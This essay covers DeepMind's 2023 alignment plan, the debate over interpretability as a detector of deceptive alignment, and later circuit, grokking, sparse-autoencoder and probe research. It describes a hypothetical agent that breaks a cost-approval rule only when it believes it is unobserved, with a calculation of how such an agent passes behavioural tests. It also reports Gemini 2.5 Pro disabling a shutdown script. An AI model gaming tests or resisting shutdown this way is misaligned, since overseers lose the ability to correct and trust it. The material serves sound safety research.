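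In the scenario Krakovna and Shah thought most likely, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization together produce a misaligned consequentialist, a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on its goal. This happens mainly during RLHF, which tends to make models more goal-directed. The system seeks power and behaves well to hide its aims, which is called deceptive alignment. Nobody detects the misalignment, partly because the system is deceptive and partly because interpretability is hard. Decision-makers may also not understand earlier warning signs in time.

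The evidence for this scenario was mixed. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna put the chance that AI causes extinction within 15 years at about 10 per cent. She said her view of AI risk rested about 60 per cent on conceptual arguments and 40 per cent on empirical examples. One of her key uncertainties was whether AI systems would be goal-directed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and power-seeking, and concludes that the evidence for extreme forms of misaligned power-seeking is "concerning but inconclusive".

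### A system that passes every test

A hypothetical AI agent manages a company's cloud computing and may rent extra servers only after a person approves the cost. In training, agents with more servers finished more work and earned better ratings, so this one learned to pursue servers as a goal. It also learned that people test agents before giving them real access and would retrain it if they saw it rent servers without approval. It therefore asks for approval whenever it thinks it is being tested.

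This agent could have resulted from specification gaming, if the raters had praised reports that concealed an unapproved purchase, or from goal misgeneralization, if they had rated every action correctly. Better ratings might not have prevented the second case, because "Clarifying AI X-risk" defines good feedback only in terms of outputs. Under that definition, feedback is still good when it rewards a misaligned system for an action it chose in order to hide its intentions. An honest agent makes the same request for approval and receives the same reward.

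Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness. A merely careless agent might forget to ask in one case out of 1,000, wherever it is. In 10,000 tests it would forget about 10 times, and the chance that it never would is about 1 in 22,000. For the deceptive agent, the expected number of violations is

n × r × m

where n is the number of tests, r is the probability that it mistakes a test for real use, and m is the probability that it rents servers without approval when it believes the situation is real. If r is 1 in 100,000 and m is one half, 10,000 tests would produce 0.05 violations on average. The agent would have about a 95 per cent chance of a perfect record, and would then break the rule half the time in real use. More realistic tests would raise r, so behavioural testing is still worth improving, but a perfect record means little unless the testers know roughly how often the agent recognizes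 a test.

A harmless agent could also represent that it is in a test, and behave the same way whether it is or not, so a researcher who looked inside the agent would have to find more than that representation. To check whether it affects the agent's behaviour, the researcher could use activation patching, copying the activations that accompany real use into a test run with fake servers to see whether the agent stops asking for approval. Even if it did, the reason might be innocent. The agent might have learned, for example, that real customers usually approve such costs in advance. To rule this out, the researcher would have to show that the agent's computation favours whichever action leads to more servers.

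### Detectors in the plan

Krakovna and Shah described training as a path through the space of possible models. By default, the path ends in a red area of highly competent models that are misaligned and cause catastrophic harm. The team wanted to identify a key point on the way, such as one where training rewarded deception, and use an alignment technique there to direct training towards a blue area of aligned models. The plan used Krakovna's 2022 division into components and enablers. Here the enablers were ways to detect models with dangerous properties:

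| Part of the plan | Aim | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Outer alignment | Scalable oversight, process-based feedback |
| Components | Inner alignment | Mitigating goal misgeneralization, red-teaming |
| Enablers | Detect misaligned reasoning | Mechanistic interpretability, cross-examination and other consistency checks |
| Enablers | Detect capability transitions | Capability evaluations, predicting sudden changes such as grokking |

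Scalable oversight means helping people supervise systems whose work they could not judge on their own, for example through debate. The enablers also included detecting goal-directedness, which DeepMind's 2022 definition of agents might help with.

A capability evaluation could show that the server agent can recognize tests or get around the approval system, but many harmless agents would have the same abilities. In cross-examination, people would question the agent about its decisions in several ways and look for contradictions. This doesn't require access to the network's internals, but an agent that lies consistently would pass. Interpretability is the only detection method in the plan that examines the agent's reasoning directly, so it matters most when the agent has those abilities and its answers are consistent.

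Krakovna and Shah named mechanistic interpretability as one of three "particularly big bets" at DeepMind, along with scalable oversight and capability evaluations. They found the components of their plan similar to those of OpenAI's, since both laboratories were working on scalable oversight based on RLHF. But they were less confident that the components would work by default, and relied more on enablers such as interpretability. OpenAI also planned to use AI tools for much of its alignment research, which was a smaller part of DeepMind's plan. Anthropic published its views on AI safety the next day, and also named mechanistic interpretability as one of the research directions it was most excited about.

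Krakovna wrote that the talk gave the Alignment team's views, that DeepMind had not officially endorsed it, and that it was neither detailed nor complete. She later changed the post's original title, "DeepMind alignment team's strategy", because some readers had thought the slides covered all of the team's thinking about an alignment plan. One reader liked the plan but found parts of it vague, and thought "mitigating goal misgeneralization" was more of a problem statement than a research component. The same is largely true of detecting misaligned reasoning, since the outline doesn't explain how an interpretability tool would recognize it.

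### Does a harmful model know what it is doing?

Krakovna and Shah ended with five "general hopes". One was that the most harmful outcomes happen when an AI "knows" it is doing something people don't want. The case for using interpretability against deceptive alignment depends heavily on this hope. If the server agent has worked out that its owners would object, that information is somewhere in the network, and a good enough tool could find it.

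A reader of "Clarifying AI X-risk" doubted that catastrophe would require such a calculating system. RLHF already rewards outputs that mislead the people who rate them, so a model could acquire misleading habits without any plan to seize power. People often mislead others by first deceiving themselves, and without deciding to, they behave better when someone is watching. The server agent might similarly learn to write reports that discourage questions about cost, without representing the fact that they mislead anyone. The reader would not necessarily expect to find deception in such a system's internal thoughts.

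One of the post's authors, speaking only for themselves, replied that AI systems able to think about deceiving people would come well before systems powerful enough to ignore people. The author argued that while humans can still switch a system off, one that never considers deceiving them will ask for help with its undesirable goal, and they will stop it. The author thought there was perhaps a 95 per cent chance that an existential catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. Assuming that it would was also useful for research, in the author's view, because the task becomes getting knowledge out of the system, which is easier than giving it a full account of human values.

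The two moved closer to agreement as the discussion went on. The author accepted that the system need not have anything like a conscious thought about deception. It was enough that it "computes some form of 'reason'" why the deceptive action is better and takes that action because of it. The reader answered that intelligent systems often rule out bad options in advance, so the network might compute nothing about the honest action, but neither considered this point central. Another commenter pointed out that people give different predictions when they have to bet on them, which suggests that even self-deception can be detectable.

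This exchange makes the first hope more believable, but it also suggests that the detector would be harder to build. A tool that searches for a plan to deceive could miss a habit that training selected because it deceives. To find the habit, researchers would have to compare what the agent reports about costs with what the network represents about them, across many subjects. The reader thought no current alignment work was on track to detect either.

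The plan to deceive may also be absent when researchers look for it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) quotes an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may contain no plan for seizing it, just as a cleaning robot in a factory has no need to plan what it would do in a jungle. The model might simply follow the rule that obeying a visible overseer is a good way to gain influence. This is a strong objection to searching a network for a ready-made plan, but a weaker one to experiments that create the opportunity, such as the patching test on the server agent, because they could trigger the planning and record it.

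### Before a model becomes superintelligent

The team also hoped its methods would only have to make a difference while training was still in a gray area between aligned and misaligned models. They would then not have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Developers had advantages during training, since they could restart it, choose all the data, and use interpretability to examine and change the model's beliefs and goals.

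In *AI #4*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz saw "a lot of good understanding" in the plan, but its hopes worried him most. He did not expect all of them to come true and asked how much the team was relying on them as assumptions. A team member, giving a personal view, replied that most of the hopes were clearly true. They said the one about superintelligence was part of the theory of change, because a technique meant for use before superintelligence exists avoids the common objection that a superintelligence would simply deceive any alignment technique.

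Mowshowitz then asked why success in the gray area would prevent failure later. The team member agreed that the plan depended on gray-area success being enough. They thought that catching early examples of deception made it "(non-trivially) more likely" that training would never reach the red area, and expected vehement disagreement. This claim is much more modest than the diagram of red and blue areas might suggest. The team member is right that nobody can dismiss a method for today's models by describing a superintelligence, but the reply doesn't show that fixing early deception removes the tendency to deceive. Fixing it might only remove the examples that researchers can recognize. Mowshowitz raised this problem about Anthropic's plan in the same issue. He expected empirical methods to work on existing models and then fail at a transition from which nobody could recover.

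One reader of the plan asked what would stop an aligned model from moving into the red area later. The reply was that an aligned model would have an incentive to preserve its goals, but would need people's help to apply them correctly in new situations. Another reader questioned whether the contest favoured developers. The reply was again that developers have advantages in training. There was also an objection that the model needs to "win" only once. The reply was that this shifts the balance somewhat but not very much, because developers also need to win only once, by building an aligned system that ends the period of acute risk.

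The plan also depends on people acting on what a detector finds. Mowshowitz pointed out that every plan of this kind needs an organization that can carry it out, especially when the next step is to pause. The team's scenario includes decision-makers who do not understand the warnings in time, and DeepMind's safety researchers could only advise them.

### Training against the detector

The team's 2022 survey did not settle whether training against a detector removes deception or hides it, and the March plan was meant to make either result useful. The team could train models against its alignment techniques and watch for signs that the models had learned to deceive those techniques. If they had, researchers could show decision-makers the results as examples of bad behaviour. The team member who answered Mowshowitz said that people had already done this sort of thing. Mowshowitz hoped that the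 techniques would detect deception when it mattered, but had little confidence that they would.

If the detector stops giving warnings after training, the model may have become honest or may have learned to hide its deception better, so an experiment like this needs a second source of information to tell which happened. Researchers could train a small model to pursue a secret goal and then train it against the detector. Because they planted the goal, they would know what the detector should find, much as a Tracr user knows the circuit in a compiled model. The result might still not apply to a large model that had acquired its own goal.

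Mowshowitz also mentioned Nate Soares's argument, "Deep Deceptiveness", that training an AI not to deceive is harder than it looks. A researcher who co-wrote "Clarifying AI X-risk" later summarized it as the claim that honesty is hard to separate from general capability. The server agent could have no thoughts about deceiving people and still find, through ordinary problem-solving, that some ways of describing its purchases lead to fewer refusals. The researcher still endorsed the threat model but remained uncertain whether systems based on language models would become goal-directed enough for deceptive alignment.

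### Hard but not impossible

The remaining hope was that interpretability is "hard but not impossible". The team member who defended the hopes thought this was clearly true, but added that interpretability might be well beyond what researchers could achieve in the time available. A detector has to work before models become superintelligent, and the hope as stated does not include that deadline.

On 17 August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël, who had taught interpretability, argued that auditing a model for deception this way was "out of reach". Hubinger had ranked interpretability in eight levels of difficulty, and only the last two offered a way to combat deception. Charbel-Raphaël thought the field had reached level 2 and had already run into negative results at level 4. He also doubted that a list of a network's features would reveal danger. A feature that responds to lies might help a model recognize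 them in other people's writing, and a model that can lie may never lie. Some behaviour also depends on the surroundings, as when an agent follows the instructions in a recipe book, so researchers cannot explain it from the network alone.

His most practical argument was that simpler methods would probably find deception first. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a GPT model, he wrote, it would more likely have used ordinary prompting than interpretability alone. He recommended consistency checks, small models built to demonstrate deception, and systems that reason in readable English. The March plan already included consistency checks alongside interpretability, so as an objection to that plan, his argument is mainly about how much effort each method deserves.

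Ryan Greenblatt, one of the commenters, thought mechanistic interpretability would probably have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. He wanted researchers to be able to take almost any randomly selected part of a model and account for 90 per cent of the optimization that training had applied to it. He estimated that the explanation of all the parts could be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. If each parameter counts as one bit and each word as ten, a model with a trillion parameters would need

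10¹² / 1,000 / 10 = 10⁸ words

or around 200,000 pages. Existing explanations usually performed worse than much smaller models, he added, even though researchers had picked the easiest cases. He saw a clearer use for high-level methods that do not try to explain every part.

In a later review of his own post, Charbel-Raphaël considered "out of reach" a little too strong and gave the claim a 30 to 70 per cent chance of being basically right. New interpretability methods had surprised him, including simple probes that detected models trained to misbehave after a trigger. But he noted that the first major audits of deception had come from studying behaviour and prompting, and he proposed a milder claim, that auditing deception without interpretability was "currently much simpler". This evidence fits his 2023 prediction fairly well, but it doesn't address the case for which DeepMind wanted interpretability,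 where a model behaves well because it recognizes the audit.

### Shah's answer

Charbel-Raphaël had singled out DeepMind's and OpenAI's interpretability research for criticism and asked for a written plan of what they expected to achieve. Shah answered in the comments on Charbel-Raphaël's post, speaking for himself and noting that members of the interpretability team had quite different views. He described the work mainly as a bet on creating new "affordances", meaning new abilities that researchers could use to build alignment techniques or improve existing ones.

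One example was a tool that could automatically make and check claims about a model's internal reasoning as it answers a question. In a debate, each AI agent could then criticize the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Shah was unsure how much this would add to cross-examination. Another tool might identify the crux of a decision, meaning the consideration that the output depends on. Adversaries could then design a situation in which that consideration changes but the correct decision doesn't, and see whether the model makes a mistake. The same tool could help explain a warning sign by showing whether the cause was deceptive alignment, specification gaming or ignorance.

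Shah mostly agreed with Greenblatt and did not claim that researchers were close to a detector for deceptive models. But he pointed out that he was considering a much wider category of work, which was why he usually said "interpretability" instead of "mechanistic interpretability". The plan of five months earlier had bet specifically on mechanistic interpretability, so his answer is a good defence of interpretability in general but a weaker defence of that bet.

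He also wrote that he doesn't usually "backchain too hard" from these theories of change to today's work, because it is hard to predict what several more years of research will make possible. He preferred to advance interpretability and watch for useful tools. In 2022, however, he and Geoffrey Irving had written that every new project on the Alignment team needed a theory of change. The two positions are compatible if a theory of change only has to make a project plausible. In that case, the argument from deceptive alignment explains why the team funded a field of research much better than it explains why the team chose a particular experiment.

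Richard Ngo, another commenter, went further and objected to judging new science by its expected uses. He argued that Galileo could not have justified astronomy that way, and that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. But Shah wrote that if principled understanding were his aim, he would not be doing basic research on interpretability.

Shah favoured applying interpretability to practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at the task. He acknowledged that some colleagues disagreed, because work aimed at a task might avoid fundamental problems such as superposition. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, makes a similar objection to a later proposal to measure the whole field by practical results. Interpretability has drawbacks that simpler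 methods don't, so if both compete on the same task, the research that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not it produced any understanding. This is a real danger for a detector of hidden goals, because on most practical tasks the model isn't hiding anything. Prompting may do just as well on those tasks, and the comparison doesn't test whether the detector works on a model that is hiding something, which is what researchers wanted it for.

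Shah also thought Charbel-Raphaël's criticism was too broad, because any technique for building aligned models could help people build more capable systems, and models could learn to trick it. Charbel-Raphaël partly agreed. He thought most alignment work was less important than governance, and had chosen to criticize interpretability as practice because it was a narrower target. He wanted DeepMind to use its prestige for papers that help people coordinate, and praised its research on goal misgeneralization and on evaluating models for extreme risks. He argued that people outside the large laboratories could do the interpretability research.

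### Interpretability in the 2025 safety paper

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a technical safety paper with a broader scope than the March plan. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) identify four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and concentrate on technical approaches to the first two. There was some continuity with the earlier work, since Zachary Kenton had co-written "Clarifying AI X-risk". Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, and Allan Dafoe, who had led its Strategy and Governance team in 2023, were also authors. A paper by this group carries more weight within the company than slides that DeepMind had not endorsed.

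Kenton and colleagues propose defending against misalignment in two ways, by building an aligned model and by limiting the harm if the model turns out to be misaligned anyway. The abstract lists interpretability among several kinds of technique that can make these defences more effective. Shah had similarly written in August 2023 that he hoped interpretability would improve existing alignment techniques. An enabler, as Krakovna defined it, also never aligned a system by itself, so the abstract's wording is weak evidence that interpretability had become less important to the company.

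The 2025 approach depends less on interpretability because it has a second line of defence, which is supposed to limit the damage even if nobody has read the model's reasoning correctly. In the 2023 scenario, a deceptive system goes undetected partly because interpretability is hard, and the outline listed nothing to contain such a system once people were using it. Without interpretability, the 2025 defences would be weaker but both would still exist, while the March 2023 plan would have had only cross-examination and similar consistency checks for detecting misaligned reasoning.

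## Testing circuit analysis on a large language model, and what followed

In July 2023, four months after Krakovna and Shah outlined the Alignment team's plan, DeepMind's interpretability researchers published their first circuit study of a large language model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues examined how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Vladimir Mikulik proposed the project, and Shah, Geoffrey Irving and Neel Nanda advised on it. The introduction includes a safety argument missing from the AlphaZero and Tracr papers: detailed knowledge of a model's reasoning could strengthen debate and process-based feedback, and help people detect deceptive alignment.

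Lieberum and colleagues wanted to fix two weaknesses in earlier circuit research. First, the models were small. Researchers had found circuits in two-layer transformers and in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and Chinchilla is about 600 times larger than that version. Second, researchers had usually traced which components pass information to each other without establishing what the information was, so they couldn't predict what the circuit would do with unfamiliar inputs.

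### A task that small models cannot do

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Lieberum and colleagues scored three sizes of Chinchilla in two ways, by the letter the model chose and by the answer text to which it assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would get 25 per cent of the questions right.

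| Parameters | Correct by letter | Correct by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle-sized model seems to have some of the knowledge but no way to use it to choose a letter. To check this, the researchers wrote questions that need no knowledge, only matching an option to a given word. The two smaller models spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not to pick the right one. Only the largest model did better than chance. The researchers suspect that the skill appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text rather than because it is hard to learn.

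Answering a multiple-choice question requires identifying the right answer and finding the letter that labels it. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how Chinchilla finds the letter, and only on six MMLU topics where it does particularly well. Both choices were reasonable for a first attempt, but they made the task much easier than anything in the March plan, which needed tools that could examine how a model reaches a decision.

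### Finding 45 components out of 5,200

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP layer, which makes 5,200 components. Each adds its output to the residual stream. At the end, the model converts the total into logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Because the outputs simply add up, a researcher can calculate what each component contributes to the logits directly:

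contribution = W_U f(p) / RMS

Here f(p) is the component's output on prompt p, and W_U is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. The model divides by RMS, the overall size of the final vector. A single run of the model gives this value for every component.

The researchers then subtracted the component's average contribution to the four letters. If a head adds 3 to the logit for C and 1 to each of the others, the average is 1.5, so its net effect on C is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A head that adds 2 to all four letters has a net effect of zero, because it helps the model answer with a letter without helping it choose which one.

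Over 128 prompts, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80 per cent of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. These 45 components made up less than 1 per cent of the model's components.

A component's direct contribution may still make no difference if later components cancel it. Lieberum and colleagues therefore used activation patching. For example, they would run the model on a question whose answer is A, replace a component's activations with those from a second question whose answer is C, and measure how much the logit for C rises. When they patched all 45 components together, they recovered most of the accuracy that Chinchilla has when run directly on the second question.

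Patching the components one at a time gave more confusing results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, perhaps because later layers weaken answers that are too confident. When the correct answer was B, almost every component had a negative total effect, and the researchers could not explain why. They did not use the total effects to shorten their list of components.

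The joint experiment is good evidence that the answer passes through these 45 components, but weaker evidence about what each one does. The components write directly to the output, so patching them all replaces most of the model's answer, however the model computed it. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of patching finds a cross-section of a circuit rather than the whole circuit.

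### From the answer's text to its letter

One of the study's example questions is when Marx thought religion would disappear. The correct option is C, a socialist revolution that removed the need for capitalist ideology. In the prompt, the letter C comes before the text of the answer. Attention heads in a language model cannot use information from later text, so the vector at the letter C contains nothing about the answer.

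Lieberum and colleagues thought the model might solve this by copying each letter forward to its answer's text and reading it off there, much as an induction head finds the word that followed an earlier name. The attention patterns ruled this out, because the heads that produce the answer attend to the letters themselves. The researchers proposed a different sequence:

1. A few heads called content gatherers attend from the last token of the prompt to the text of the correct answer and bring information about it to the last position. The most important is head 18 in layer 24, which has a small direct effect on the output but a very large total effect.
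2. "Correct letter" heads use this information to work out which letter to attend to.
3. They copy that letter's identity to the last position, which raises its logit. The heads can read this identity at the letter's own position, because MLP layers in the early and middle part of the network have already written it there.
4. Later "amplification" heads probably strengthen the result.

The researchers did not test every connection in this sequence, and they left open how the content gatherers recognize the right answer.

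The correct letter heads were only one group among the 32. "Single letter" heads mostly attend to one fixed letter whichever answer is correct, and "uniform" heads attend about equally to all four. Most of the 13 MLP layers help strongly when one or two particular letters are correct, but have little effect or even do harm when another letter is correct. Chinchilla's good score comes partly from a general method and partly from components with much narrower effects. Looking inside the model revealed this mix, which a behavioural test would have missed because it measures only the score.

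### Compressing the heads

Lieberum and colleagues studied the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to find out what information these heads use. A head computes a query vector at the position that receives information, here the last token, and a key vector at each position it can attend to. It attends most to the position whose key has the largest dot product with the query.

The researchers collected these vectors from 1,024 prompts and split each one into its average and its difference from the average, so that q = q̄ + q′ and k = k̄ + k′. The dot product then has four parts:

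q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′

Only the last part contained significant information about which letter was correct. The researchers applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the differences q′ and k′. Three directions captured about 65 to 80 per cent of the variation. When they reduced the queries and keys to these three directions, the heads worked just as well on ordinary MMLU questions.

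In a plot of one of these heads, the keys for A, B, C and D sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each correct letter cluster in the same direction as that letter's key, though less neatly. The number three is less informative than it looks, because any four points fit in three dimensions, so a head that has to tell four labels apart never needs more. The compression shows that little else affects what the head does on these questions, but not what the directions mean. They might stand for "third item in the list" or for "the letter C", because the third item in an ordinary question is always C.

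### When the labels changed

DeepMind's 2021 maze experiments had dealt with the same kind of problem by separating two things that always occurred together. Lieberum and colleagues did this with the answer labels. They guessed that the three directions represented an item's place in a list, changed the prompts, and checked whether the compressed heads still helped the model:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
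|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons between answers, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | The compressed heads recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | Chinchilla did badly even without any intervention, and the heads seemed not to contribute |

The loss here is the penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. If the heads tracked only an item's place in the list, random letters should have made no difference. If they tracked only the letters A to D, the compressed heads should have been useless with other letters. The result fell between these predictions. With random letters, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the usual directions but were closer to their averages, so the signal was weaker. Chinchilla may combine a general feature with one tied to specific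 letters, or it may have a single list feature that works best for A, B, C, D because that sequence was the most common in its training data. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

The test with numbers is harder to interpret because the researchers also had to reword the prompt to make it work. But the heads paid almost no attention to the numbers, so the failure seems to come from where the heads attend rather than what they copy.

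Lieberum and colleagues summarized the heads' method in a few lines of pseudocode that number the items, find the number of the correct one, and raise the logit of the label at that position. They warned that these descriptions are correct only "to a first approximation". Someone who relied on them could not predict what Chinchilla would do with the labels 1, 2, C and D. They concluded that short programs like this may suit a rough account of a whole circuit, but a detailed account probably has to keep the original matrices.

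The methods for locating components scaled to a model of this size, which had not been certain beforehand. The same heads were mostly responsible for the answers to the researchers' artificial questions, so the circuit was not specific to six MMLU topics. But the explanation of what the heads compute became unreliable when the labels changed, even though the task had known right answers and the researchers had chosen it for its simplicity. The detector that the March plan called for would have to remain reliable when a model moves from tests to real use, which is a much bigger change than new labels. Lieberum and colleagues called their own results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory", and said future work should automate more of this very laborious analysis.

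### Layers that compensate for each other

McGrath set out to run automated ablation studies with an algorithm similar to ACDC, the method that Conmy and colleagues tested on Tracr models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which he wrote with Rahtz, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and others, explains why this was harder than it seemed.

They studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. For each layer they measured the direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and the total effect, which is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output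 removes that layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

To find the reason, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after. In their examples, removing an attention layer caused another attention layer slightly later in the network to contribute more. They named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when somebody cut one off. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the logit of the preferred answer, also compensated by pushing it down less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing.

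The two effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the logit for "baseball". If a researcher ablates it and later layers make up 1.4, the logit falls by only 0.6, so the layer appears to contribute less than a third of what it adds in the intact network. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variation in the later compensation.

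Earlier researchers had found similar "backup" heads in GPT-2 and suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout switches off units at random during training, so a network does better if it has spares. DeepMind had trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout cannot explain them here. McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may occasionally break a component, which would make some redundancy useful, but they call this conjecture.

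The finding changes how to read older ablation studies. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues found that removing highly selective units often did little harm, which suggested that those units were unimportant. McGrath and colleagues cite that study and argue that removing a network's more important components may harm its performance least. The finding might also explain why the two strongest components in the 70-billion-parameter model had such small total effects. Lieberum and colleagues suspected backup behaviour in some of their results, but nobody had tested whether it was the cause.

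For a safety researcher, the practical difficulty is that ablation can give a false negative. Suppose someone suspects that an attention layer makes an AI agent behave well only in tests, ablates it, and sees no change in behaviour. The layer may be irrelevant, or a later layer may have compensated for its loss. The researcher would have to measure the later layers to tell which. Ablation still gives some information, because the compensation is usually incomplete. McGrath and colleagues looked only at whole layers and at one logit, so they could not tell whether the replacement layer does the same work as the missing one or just happens to favour the same word. Their paper discusses what the effect means for interpretability and language modelling, and does not mention safety.

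### Predicting when a network will stop memorizing

The Alignment team's May 2022 project list included explaining grokking. Shah, who co-wrote that list, also co-wrote *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (September 2023) with Varma and other colleagues. They ask why a network that has already memorized its training examples perfectly should change at all, let alone suddenly learn the general rule.

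Their answer depends on weight decay, a common addition to the training loss that penalizes large parameters:

loss = prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. A network can lower its prediction error by giving larger logits to answers it already gets right, but larger logits usually require larger parameters. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small parameters. Suppose a memorizing circuit and a circuit for the general rule give equally confident answers, but the squared parameters sum to 100 in the first and 36 in the second. Replacing the memorizing circuit with the general one would cut the penalty from 50α to 18α without making any training answer worse. If the network also learns the general circuit more slowly, it will show grokking, memorizing the training examples first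 and improving on new ones much later.

A simple simulation with two competing lookup tables behaved this way. Performance on new examples never improved when the researchers made the general solution less efficient, and it improved without delay when they let the network learn both solutions equally fast.

The theory also makes predictions that nobody had tested. A memorizing circuit must store each new example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows. The general rule already covers new examples, so its efficiency should stay the same. At some critical size, the two must be equally efficient. Below that size, training should favour memorization, even in a network that has already learned the rule.

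Varma and colleagues tested this mainly on one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible sums. To measure memorization alone, they trained networks on random answers, which have no rule to learn. As the number of examples rose, these networks did need larger parameters to produce the same logits, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

In the most striking test, the researchers took networks that answered every sum correctly and kept training them on only part of the same data. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, which they call "ungrokking". The drop was sharp, and it came at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay, as the theory had predicted. They found the same pattern on several other tasks. Networks usually forget when they train on something new, but these networks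 saw nothing new. Predicting such an unexpected result is much better evidence for the theory than explaining results the researchers had already seen.

There is weaker evidence for "semi-grokking", a late rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are evenly matched. The theory allowed for it but did not require it. The researchers trained 200 networks with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least 6 clearly showed semi-grokking. One of them reached 83 per cent accuracy.

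Varma and colleagues consider their theory's dependence on weight decay its biggest limitation, since grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. They suspect that another feature of training has a similar effect in those cases.

The March 2023 plan had included predicting sudden changes like grokking. The theory is less useful for this than its success on modular addition suggests. It predicts whether a network will end up with the general rule but not how long this will take, which Varma and colleagues list as an unsolved puzzle. They also expect a sharp change only when a task has two distinct kinds of solution with nothing in between. A large language model learns many circuits that differ in speed and efficiency, so its abilities may not appear suddenly. Ungrokking is a practical reason for caution, because the results of testing a model's abilities may no longer hold after further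 training on a small dataset. The paper presents grokking as a puzzle about how networks generalize and does not discuss safety.

### Changes of method, 2023 to 2026

All three papers appeared under the name Google DeepMind because Alphabet had merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023. McGrath left that year, and Nanda took over the interpretability team. According to a Google DeepMind progress update, the team's two main goals by 2024 were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study how they work. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a very large set. Researchers hoped that each direction would stand for one concept, which would undo superposition.

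In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the method had performed worse than a much older one. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's openly available models. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other datasets, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A linear probe, the type of tool McGrath and colleagues had used on AlphaZero, was almost perfect. A classifier using a single direction from a sparse autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. Classifiers using about 20 directions could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the test examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

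The autoencoders had helped the researchers spot misleading patterns in their data, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could too. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority without giving them up. Shortly before, Nanda and Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the ACDC paper, had advertised jobs in applied interpretability in a post that appears in Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*.

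At the start of December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained that the team no longer aimed at complete reverse engineering. Under the new approach, described in the accompanying post *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for a safety problem and try the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, and nobody had needed to look at its activations. This is close to what Charbel-Raphaël had predicted in 2023. One reader objected that so much attention to theories of change steers people away from important scientific discoveries. The team accepts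 that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much basic science to do.

Probes have meanwhile gone into use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the findings informed the deployment of such probes in the public versions of Gemini. A probe reuses activations the model already computes, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check every request. The best results came from having the probe handle clear cases and pass the rest, about 8 per cent of requests, to a language model. These probes look for harmful intentions in the user, whereas the 2023 plan was about intentions in the model. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones until the researchers redesigned them, and the new designs still do little to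 stop attackers who adapt their prompts to evade them.
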